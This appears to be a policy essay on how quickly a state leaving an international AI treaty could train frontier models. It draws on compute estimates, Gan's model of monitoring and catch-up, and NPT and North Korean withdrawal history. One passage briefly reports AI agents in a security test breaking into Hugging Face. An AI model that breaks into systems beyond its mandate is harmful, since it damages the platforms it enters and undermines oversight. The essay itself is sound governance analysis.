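Suppose that a departing state has 100,000 H100s. This is not an exotic number, since Megaspeed alone imported more processors than that. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training and about half as fast as the 8-bit setting. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this rate. Then:

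100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that speed, the state would reach the MIRI draft's prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

The larger number matters because of a disclosure by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. By this measure, 100,000 chips could repeat the training computation for any one of those models in about a month.

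"Most" allows for larger models. In the same discussion, the user Vladimir Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable line, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed that the company's next large run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, a state aiming for the larger model would have to train for about five times as long on the same hardware.

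| Size of the run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited threshold in the MIRI draft) | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Nesov's supposition for Fable 5.0) | 2.4 years | 3 months | 9 days |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Nesov's guess for the next large run) | 12 years | 14 months | 6 weeks |

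All these times assume that the training run succeeds on the first attempt, on chips that are already connected and do not break down, so they are best treated as minimums for the training step alone.

### Why crossing the threshold is not the same as having a dangerous system

A state that trained for seven hours would have broken the MIRI draft's limit, but would probably have nothing better than the models anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, both above the limit. The MIRI researchers deliberately set the limit low because they thought setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

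The threshold is useful because it lets inspectors prove a violation well before the danger is certain. But the time a state needs to cross it is a poor guide to how soon other governments would face a threat.

Compute is also an imprecise measure of what a model can do. Engineers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and measure its errors with a number called loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149. The tests used different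 settings, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

A state that leaves with weights it trained lawfully could skip pretraining and go straight to reinforcement learning, so 29 days might overstate the time it needs. A state that repeated the pretraining but did not know how to do the later stages well could spend the full 29 days and end up with a mediocre model.

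Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP may already have some dangerous abilities. AI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP"). Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP, which the 100,000 chips would reach in about three days.

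An AI system that can hack a company is far less capable than the superintelligence that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. Nobody can calculate how long a state would need to build superintelligence, because nobody knows how large the training run would have to be or whether present methods would work at any size. A departing state could probably match the models of 2026 within months, but the time it would need to go well beyond them depends mainly on research.

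### Research could slow a breakout

Before the final training run, engineers test methods, mostly on smaller models, and discard the ones that fail. If the final run used a fifth of a project's computing, a project with a 29-day final run would take about five months in total on the same chips. A state that already had a working method could skip most of the testing.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies limit the share of compute they spend on making models more capable and use the rest to serve customers and study safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. The estimate implies that a shortage of compute for experiments can slow even companies with all the staff, data and weights they want.

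Small experiments can also mislead researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this would do little to slow AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months at the scales they use. But researchers who had spent years working below 10²⁴ FLOP under the MIRI draft would not know which of their ideas worked well at 10²⁶, and would have to find out after their state left the agreement.

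Staff might be harder to replace than chips. During a long pause, some researchers would have left for other work, and others might refuse to join a project that their government had once called a danger to humanity. Skills also fade. The United States spent years relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in one of its nuclear warheads, after the original workers had left and the factory had closed. An agreement that banned research for ten years might cause a similar loss of expertise in AI, although AI engineers leave behind code that others can run.

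The departing state might also have fewer chips than it had before leaving, if the remaining parties stopped selling to it or if the agreement had provided for disabling some of its stock. With a tenth of the chips, a training run would take ten times as long.

### Research could also go faster than it does now

AI systems already do some AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the work, even if training runs grow little. A state that kept such a model would keep some of its research capacity even if its researchers quit.

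How much faster this makes research is unclear. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but both METR and the company's own researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret what they saw. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other governments will have little hope of answering the question for a state that has just expelled its inspectors if invited auditors cannot answer it at a willing company.

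Measures of progress can also differ. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the models' scores on capability tests has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Someone forecasting from the loss would predict a much faster breakout than someone forecasting from the scores.

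A departing state could gain computing power for research without buying anything. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable before the limit and 19% after it. A government that left such an agreement could order its companies to return to the earlier split, which would more than triple the compute available for research as soon as they turned customers away.

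Better methods would also save time. Nesov guesses that techniques discovered in 2026 let developers reach a given level of ability with about a third of the compute. An improvement of that size would cut the 29-day run to about ten days. Under an agreement like Plan A, which makes nearly all research public, the departing state would have every published improvement.

### How a pause shortens the time to respond

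Chips could also accumulate. Gan, who used a two-country game to show when a threat to restart is credible, also models how compute growth during a pause changes the time available to use that threat.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Under the agreement both pause, the leader just as its AI becomes able to automate machine learning engineering. Gan measures capability from 0 at that point to 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Gan asks how long the follower, if it secretly restarted, would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

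The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge that the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. If a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the two countries and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then:

follower's speed = a + δG

Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, because there is less left to learn. The last stretch depends on the follower's own slower research. If both a and δ stay constant, the time to catch up is:

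T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

For example, if diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, a follower that was six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Catching up again takes 12 months.

Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause and that their compute doubles every six months, so after two years they have 16 times as much. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast at month 24 as at the start, even though neither country had advanced in the meantime.

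| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

With 16 times the chips, the 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take less than two days instead of 29. In Gan's model, the catch-up time only halves over the same period because it also includes research.

A shorter catch-up time makes the agreement harder to police, because inspectors have less time to reach the 32% chance of detection that deters cheating under Gan's payoffs. Suppose inspectors detect a violation at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months. The chance of detection within the window is then 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is about 0.383. Inspectors need a rate of 0.032 a month if the window is 12 months, and 0.067 if it is 5.7 months.

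In Gan's units, each country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from racing. Monitoring costs each of them 27 times the detection rate, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the response window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time drops below it at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would be better off racing than paying for the inspections.

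This result depends heavily on some inputs and hardly at all on others.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
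| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months only because the planned pause lasts 36 months. After 31.8 months, a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.2 months after two years. Deterring it at the start would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at first, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, below the 4.4 months the follower would need. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore become harder to sustain as the two grew more equal in compute.

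### How much weight the model can bear

The model's inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18-month development period, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's work, then chose the speeds of research and diffusion to reproduce them. The 12 months is therefore an input, and only the decline from 12 to 5.7 months is a result of the model. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Gan acknowledges that the payoffs and the monitoring cost aren't based on data either.

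In the scenario, a race between the two countries has about an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure in Gan's main example. That risk is too high for the leader's threat to restart to be credible until after six months of safety research. Cooperation is then worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is instead assumed to be 28%, cooperation stops being worthwhile almost immediately, because the countries have less to gain from it.

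The figure of month 18.9 is too uncertain to quote as the life expectancy of an AI treaty. It is much more certain that, whatever the exact numbers, a state needs less and less time to break out if compute keeps growing while the permitted level of capability stays fixed. This effect would be strongest under an agreement like Plan A, which lets the chip stock grow, and would disappear under one that froze it.

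Gan's catch-up times apply when the follower advances in secret. After an open exit, the remaining country could begin restarting the same day, and it could also try to keep its knowledge from reaching the departing state. Removing the spread of knowledge from Gan's equations lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 20 at the start of the pause. At month 24 it adds only about two months, from 5.7 to 7.7, because by then the follower has so many chips that it depends less on learning from others. Withholding knowledge would achieve still less if the research were already public.

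The situation is worse if the leader leaves, because it has no gap to close and every month of work puts it further ahead. Gan assumes, rather than calculates, that the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 12.4.

### Would a lead of a few months be decisive?

The calculation so far has assumed that being overtaken is a strategic defeat, which Gan points out does not follow from the model. In one simulation, the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower passes the paused leader, but then has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower would gain only what it could do while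 temporarily ahead.

Between equally matched states, how long cooperation remains the better choice depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, Gan's agreement can never start. If it takes 12 months, cooperating is better until month 12.4, and if a state must complete all 18 months, until month 22.8.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would be decisive. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but could not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own or dominating Eastern Europe. It had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant starting another world war. A state with a few months' lead in AI would have similar problems. It would have to trust the new system, find a use for it that a rival could not survive, and do so before the rival caught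 up. If the plan required factories or weapons, those would take time to build, and a rival with nuclear missiles could retaliate in the meantime.

North Korea did not need a lead, because a handful of bombs could help deter an attack even though the United States had thousands. A state that left an AI agreement for defensive reasons, such as protecting its networks from a rival's AI, might likewise be satisfied with catching up.

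The argument that a lead could be decisive depends on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. On Gan's full-speed path, the first three months cover about 4% of the distance between the two milestones and the last three cover about half. A three-month lead would therefore mean slightly better models early on, but near the end it could mean having systems that outperform every human scientist while the rival is only halfway between the milestones. Nuclear weapons did not help anyone design better ones in this way, so the American nuclear monopoly is a weaker precedent than it first appears.

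Governments would have to decide how to respond to an exit without knowing whether development would accelerate like that. A government that believed a three-month lead could be permanent would treat it as an emergency, even if the departing state only wanted to catch up.

If, as MIRI fears, nobody could control a superintelligence, then how soon the departing state could build any dangerous system matters far more than how large a lead it would have over its rivals. A rival that restarted its own programme to keep up would only add a second chance of disaster.

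## Does fast breakout make a notice period useless?

With 100,000 H100s, a state could repeat the training of a leading 2026 model in about a month. A treaty notice period of three or twelve months would last longer than that breakout. The notice period helps other governments only if the state respects it, and North Korea treated the NPT's notice requirement differently in its 1993 and 2003 withdrawal announcements.

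### What governments can do with the time

The NPT's negotiators expected the Security Council to use the three-month notice period. Bunn and Timerbaev, who took part in the negotiations, explain in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that Council members would have time to consult, find out what the withdrawal might lead to, and negotiate a resolution. Inspectors can use the same months to check what the departing state has. Other governments can prepare sanctions, strengthen their defences or get their own AI projects ready to restart.

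A notice period also gives the departing state time to reconsider, or its voters time to elect a new government. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and was out for 107 days.

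### The deadline of June 1993

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993. The Security Council adopted its mild Resolution 825 on 11 May, and the talks that settled the matter began in New York only on 2 June, with ten days of the notice period left. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, North Korea never offered to admit inspectors during that period, so governments learned little about what it was hiding.

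Quinones (2008), the American note-taker, described the last two days in *VOA Note #13*. North Korea's chief negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, stalled in the hope that a last-minute crisis would bring concessions. Robert Gallucci, who led the American side, kept repeating his position. By the end of 10 June, Kang had won nothing beyond what Gallucci had offered that morning. But Washington was under pressure too, because it feared that other states would follow North Korea out of the treaty.

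The two sides reached a compromise on 11 June. The Americans wanted North Korea to remain a member, and a North Korean delegate, Li Yong-ho, proposed that it "suspend" its withdrawal instead. Gallucci accepted this in exchange for a promise to maintain safeguards, and North Korea stayed in the treaty. Afterwards Kang took Gallucci aside and warned that North Korea's military would block any progress if the Americans kept using the term "special inspection". The IAEA had demanded that kind of access in February, and the demand had prompted North Korea's notice. Gallucci eventually agreed to keep the term out of future statements and agreements.

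A longer notice period might not have produced a better bargain. A negotiator who holds out until the last day will do so whether the period is three months or twelve. Extra time helps more reliably with inspections and with preparing a response, since neither depends on the other side's willingness to settle.

### One day in January 2003

Under the compromise, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary" (*Joint Statement of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 1993, in the PA-X database of peace agreements). This wording was a flaw that mattered ten years later. In a later statement on the IAEA's website, North Korea called the suspension a provisional measure that assumed talks with the United States would continue.

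On Friday, 10 January 2003, North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal", according to the statement in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. It reasoned that its notice period had stopped in 1993 with one day left. North Korea's ambassador gave the effective date as 11 January, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003) reported that the Security Council's president passed the letter to the other members on the day of the announcement and expected consultations "sometime next week", by which time North Korea would, by its own count, have already left.

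ElBaradei replied that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. Bunn and Timerbaev saw another problem with the one-day claim, which was that North Korea's reasons had changed. The 1993 notice cited a military exercise and the alleged bias of the inspectors. In 2003, North Korea complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning to attack it. These new reasons were not in the 1993 notice, so if North Korea was relying on them, it owed the other parties a new notice.

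In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the American law professor Kirgis (2003) agreed that North Korea had broken the notice requirement, but doubted that this made the withdrawal invalid. Article X requires a departing state to give three months' notice, but does not state that the withdrawal has no effect until the three months have passed. A state that gives less notice might still be out of the treaty, though in theory it might owe compensation to anyone it harmed.

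The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because it says only that a departing state "shall give notice" a certain time in advance. Drafters could easily correct this by stating when a withdrawal takes effect, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. They could also provide that suspending a notice cancels it, so that a state that later decides to leave after all has to begin a new notice period.

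Better wording would not have helped in 2003, because the other governments had plenty of time. None of them had to accept the one-day claim, and North Korea's first nuclear test came 45 months later. On the day of the announcement, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said the matter would "ultimately have to go to the Security Council" but gave no date. The White House spokesman described the exit as secondary to the news that North Korea had been violating the treaty. North Korea's ambassador warned that his country would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The governments disagreed about what to do, and another three months would probably not have changed that.

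North Korea also had to give reasons for leaving. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compared its exit with the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and found that the duty to give reasons had restrained neither government, and that none of their reasons was persuasive.

### How long should a state have to wait?

Treaties and proposals differ widely on the length of notice.

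| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The state must give its reasons |
| NPT | 3 months | The state must give its reasons to the parties and the Security Council |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | The agreement itself would end after five years unless extended |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | The state must give its reasons to the other party |
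| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No reasons needed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state at war remains bound until the war ends |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | The state must cooperate with inspectors |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | One party's notice ended the treaty for all |

Twelve months is also the default notice period in general treaty law when an agreement allows withdrawal but sets no period, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). The paper cites research showing that more than half of a sample of agreements depart from this default. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give inspectors time to establish that the departing state could not build dangerous AI afterwards. They were also concerned that others could follow if one country left.

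Finke arrived at four months differently. He imagines a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind. It obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members want to stay ahead of it, so one of them gives notice. If the notice period is longer than the construction time, the outsider could begin training while that member is still bound by the agreement.

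The next question is how fast anyone can build a data centre. Finke assumes that the training limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. He reports that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one frontier facility was built in about four. He uses the faster figure, which protects the member against an outsider that builds as fast as anyone has so far.

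Four months is therefore the longest that a member could safely wait in this scenario, while the 12 months in the MIRI draft is closer to a minimum, the time that the remaining parties need to protect themselves. This is part of the reason the two figures differ. Neither measures how quickly a member could race ahead after leaving. A member that already has data centres does not have to build one, so construction times are almost no help in estimating its breakout time.

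Finke's figure also depends on his assumptions. If the members noticed the construction site two months late, a four-month notice period would keep them bound for two months after the outsider's building was ready. A lower training limit would shorten the notice period, because smaller data centres take less time to build. For the low limit in the MIRI draft, Finke's method would probably give much less than four months. But he also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or foresee an outsider's growth in computing power. If they tracked chips as closely as MIRI proposes, they would see the danger earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

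*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so roughly 24 of the 86 would have a period that short or shorter. Four months would therefore not be unusual, but the right length for an ordinary treaty depends on how fast its subject changes, and few subjects change as fast as AI. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

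### Adding notice to breakout time

The value of notice depends on how long it is compared with the breakout time. Let N be the notice period and B the breakout time, both in months. If the departing state respects the limits until its exit takes effect and then begins prohibited work, other governments have N + B months from the announcement before it breaks out.

If the state secretly starts the prohibited work on or before the day it gives notice, the notice period adds nothing to the breakout time B. If others discover the work D months after it begins, they have at most B − D months to stop it.

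The table below applies this to two cases. The first uses the NPT's three-month notice period and the 45 months North Korea took from announcement to test. The second uses the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period and a breakout time of one month. In both cases, a state that cheats starts work on the day it gives notice, and others discover this half a month later.

| | N = 3, B = 45 | N = 12, B = 1 |
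|---|---|---|
| Warning if the state waits | 48 months | 13 months |
| Share of that warning due to notice | 6% | 92% |
| Warning if the state cheats | 44.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Share of the warning lost through cheating | 7% | 96% |

Fast breakout makes a notice period more valuable to other governments but less dependable. When breakout is slow, they have about four years whether or not the state respects the notice period. When it is fast, nearly all their warning comes from the notice. But ignoring the notice period is also far more tempting then, because a state that cheats can finish before anyone has organised a response.

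The 6% figure probably understates what notice could have been worth in North Korea's case, because it counts the 45 months to the first test. North Korea might have been able to assemble a weapon within about three months of its announcement. With B = 3, an honoured notice period would have provided half of a six-month warning. The one-month figure for AI probably overstates the value of notice, because it covers only a repeat of an existing model. If a much more dangerous system took two years, 12 months' notice would provide a third of the warning.

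The average warning time is of little help to a government planning for this. Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that the departing state will wait. In the fast case, its average warning is nearly seven months, but it will have either 13 months or two weeks. A response that takes seven months to prepare would come too late half the time.

### Keeping the limits in force until the last day

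The remaining parties get the 13 months only if the training limits and the inspections continue throughout the notice period. The inspections would also have to be quick. To have a 90% chance of catching cheating within 15 days, inspectors would need to find it in about six and a half days on average, assuming they discover it at a steady average rate. Inspectors who visit a site once a quarter could not do that. Monitoring devices that report daily might, and the IAEA did learn within a day that North Korea had cut its seals.

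A state could also openly stop respecting the limits during its notice period. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the INF Treaty and suspended its own obligations at the same time, saying that Russia had already broken the treaty. The law of treaties allows a party to suspend a treaty in response to another party's serious breach. According to Finke, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, alleging that the United States was not complying.

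Suspension would be especially damaging in an AI agreement. A government could accuse its rival of hiding chips, suspend the training limit the same day, and finish its model 11 months before its notice expired. Drafters could restrict suspension more than general treaty law does, for example by keeping the training limit in force until an independent panel has ruled on the accusation. A government that believed its rival was cheating would find such a rule hard to accept unless the panel could decide within days.

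### Could notice start a race or invite an attack?

The other great power might respond to a notice by preparing to race. This fear is realistic, but a notice period at least lets both sides start at the same time. Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in December 1934 did not prevent a race, but it kept Japan from getting a head start, because every party knew that the limits would end on 31 December 1936. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937. Japan had been designing its giant battleship Yamato since 1934, but laid its keel ten months after Britain began.

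The MIRI draft would not guarantee a simultaneous start, because each party has to give its own 12 months' notice. If the United States took three weeks to respond to a Chinese notice with its own, it would remain bound for three weeks after China was free, which is most of the time a one-month breakout would take. A clause releasing both powers on the same date would remove this delay, but it would also let either one end the agreement's main restraint for both.

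A notice might also provoke an attack. The MIRI draft permits force against a state that "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence, and a rival could easily interpret a notice of withdrawal as evidence of that intention. The rival would then have up to a year to plan an attack. A government that foresaw this might prefer to give no notice and work in secret.

North Korea's experience gives less support than it first seems to for the fear that giving notice invites an attack. Bunn and Rhinelander describe American preparations to attack the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and former President Jimmy Carter's mission to Pyongyang, as if they had come before North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal. Carter went in June 1994, a year after the suspension and just after North Korea had unloaded the fuel from its reactor. The unloading alarmed Washington more than the notice had. Israel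 and the United States later bombed Iran even though it had not given notice of withdrawal.

In both cases the attackers, or would-be attackers, were responding to what a state could soon build. A state that gave notice and let inspectors stay would give evidence that it had not started building. Scher and colleagues similarly say that cooperation during the notice period would help the other parties avoid using force. But their draft does not promise safety to a state that cooperates. It could do so by ruling out an attack based on a notice alone, as long as the state kept to the limits and admitted inspectors. Without such a promise, a weaker state would have good reason to hide its plans.

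### Preparing for exit within the rules

A departing state can do a lot of useful work without breaking any limit. Bunn and Rhinelander note that governments have usually understood even the NPT to let non-nuclear-weapon states produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium, as long as they declare the material and do not make weapons from it.

Finke raises the same problem for an agreement with a fixed end date. Developers confident that the limits would lapse could spend the preceding months preparing. The parties might then have to limit preparation too, which would be harder to enforce. A notice period would give developers the same incentive to prepare.

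A state can shorten its breakout by preparing lawfully, but it cannot shorten the notice period this way. If notice lasts N months, breakout takes B months, and the state lawfully completes P months of the breakout before its exit takes effect, the other parties have N + B − P months of warning. P cannot be greater than B, so the warning never falls below N. When breakout takes a month and notice is 12 months, preparation can reduce the warning from 13 months to 12 at worst. When breakout takes 45 months and notice is three, preparation could in principle reduce it from 48 months to three. A long notice period is therefore a good defence against lawful preparation, provided that the state does not start the prohibited part of the work until its exit takes effect.

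The departing state might still be in a stronger position after a long notice period than before it. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a month-long training run would take about a week by the end of a year's notice. The agreement could prevent this by halting deliveries of new chips to any state that gives notice.

### When a government is too frightened to wait

A long notice period is hardest to honour when a government feels least able to wait. Finke argues that an agreement which leaves its members too little freedom to change course makes violations more likely, especially in AI, where a government's view of the risks may change quickly. In his scenario, an outsider finishes a data centre in four months, and a member bound by 12 months' notice would have to stay under the limit for another eight. Many governments would break the agreement rather than wait that long.

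The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines offers recent evidence both for and against the usefulness of a notice period. It requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 because they feared Russia, and all waited the six months. Ukraine, which Russia was already attacking, could not lawfully leave while the war lasted. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, and other parties objected that the treaty did not allow this.

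Shortening the notice period for everyone would reduce the pressure on a frightened state, but it would also weaken a reason to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* summarises the theory that the right to leave insures a state against changed circumstances, while long notice protects it from another state's sudden exit. A state deciding whether to join an AI agreement would want both protections.

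An agreement could instead set a normal notice period of 12 months and a shorter one of perhaps four, which would apply if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a prohibited data centre or that another member had broken the limits. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that the 1962 British and American draft of the test-ban treaty also tied exit to particular events. It listed acceptable reasons for withdrawal, including a violation by another party and a nuclear test by a country outside the treaty, and let a state that wanted to leave ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. The Soviet Union preferred general wording, partly to avoid seeming to refer to China, and the list was dropped.

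A shorter notice period would work only if someone could confirm the emergency quickly and neither great power could block the finding. Even then, it would help only a government that trusted the inspectors. A government that believed they had missed a rival's secret project would have no confirmed emergency to cite, so it would have to either wait 12 months or break the agreement.

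## Which obligations could still bind a state after it leaves?

A notice period delays a state's exit but does not restrict what the state does afterwards. After North Korea left, other NPT members argued that some duties outlast membership. These duties concerned past violations and imported equipment, and would have placed little burden on North Korea.

### What NPT members argued after 2003

In May 2005 the United States told an NPT review conference that a state which broke the treaty and then left would still be accountable for the breach. *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) reports that the United States also thought a departing state should not keep benefiting from nuclear equipment it had imported as a member. Suppliers could ask the state to stop using the equipment, destroy it or send it back, and could reserve those rights in their supply agreements. European governments made similar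 proposals. Ford reports that Germany, for example, wanted to restrict to peaceful use all the nuclear material and technology that a departing state had obtained as a member.

The argument about past violations is the less controversial of the two. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* describes a general consensus on it among NPT members and says the principle is not new. The principle follows from Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal frees a state from future duties under the treaty but does not cancel obligations that arose before it left. A state that hid plutonium in 1990 and left in 2003 would still be responsible for hiding it, but the treaty would not require it to declare plutonium it separated in 2004.

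It is harder to keep control of imported equipment. A statement published in Scoop's *NPT Cluster 3* explains that international verification ends once a state leaves the NPT, unless another safeguards agreement covers its facilities. The Security Council tried to fill this gap in 2009 with Resolution 1887. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009), "affirms" that a state remains responsible for earlier violations. But it only "urges" suppliers to insist on continuing safeguards, and "encourages" them to insist on a right to get the equipment back. Twelve countries were still asking the NPT's members to recommend much the same measures in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), but that year's review conference ended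 without an agreed document.

Rules about imports barely constrained North Korea because its bomb plutonium came from a reactor it had built itself, which no supplier could ask to have back. The Soviet Union had supplied a small research reactor under a separate safeguards agreement, but the plutonium did not come from that reactor. The two power reactors promised in the Agreed Framework were never finished. When the foreign construction crews left the site in January 2006, North Korea kept their vehicles and machinery, which suggests it would also have refused to return anything more useful.

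Responsibility for past violations did not restrain North Korea either, because nobody enforced it. Bunn and Rhinelander complained that the Security Council had not even decided whether North Korea could leave the treaty and keep a plant for separating plutonium.

Suppliers would have more leverage over imported AI chips. But the nuclear proposals would also require a state to give up any bomb material it made with imported equipment. The AI equivalent would be a model trained on imported chips, and a state could hand over the model's weights while keeping a copy.

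### Promises, removal and hardware

Post-exit obligations fall into three kinds, which depend on different things once the state has gone.

| Kind | Nuclear example | AI example | What it depends on after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Keeping imported equipment under safeguards | Continuing to admit inspectors | The departing government's will, or pressure from others |
| Physical removal before exit | Shipping spent fuel abroad | Shipping out or destroying chips | Whether the state hid anything, and how fast it can replace what it lost |
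| Restriction built into hardware | Codes that stop an ally from arming American bombs on its soil | Chips that stop working without foreign approval | Whether the restriction holds |

Removal would have made the most difference in North Korea. The Agreed Framework envisaged that the 8,000 spent fuel rods would eventually leave the country, but only once the power reactors were well advanced, so the rods were still in their pool in December 2002. Without them, North Korea would have had to make new plutonium in a reactor that yielded about 6 kilograms a year. It would have needed about 16 months of operation to produce the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantity, and more time to unload and reprocess the fuel. With the rods, it could separate that much in five to eight weeks. (It may also have had undeclared plutonium from before 1992, which nobody could have removed without finding it.)

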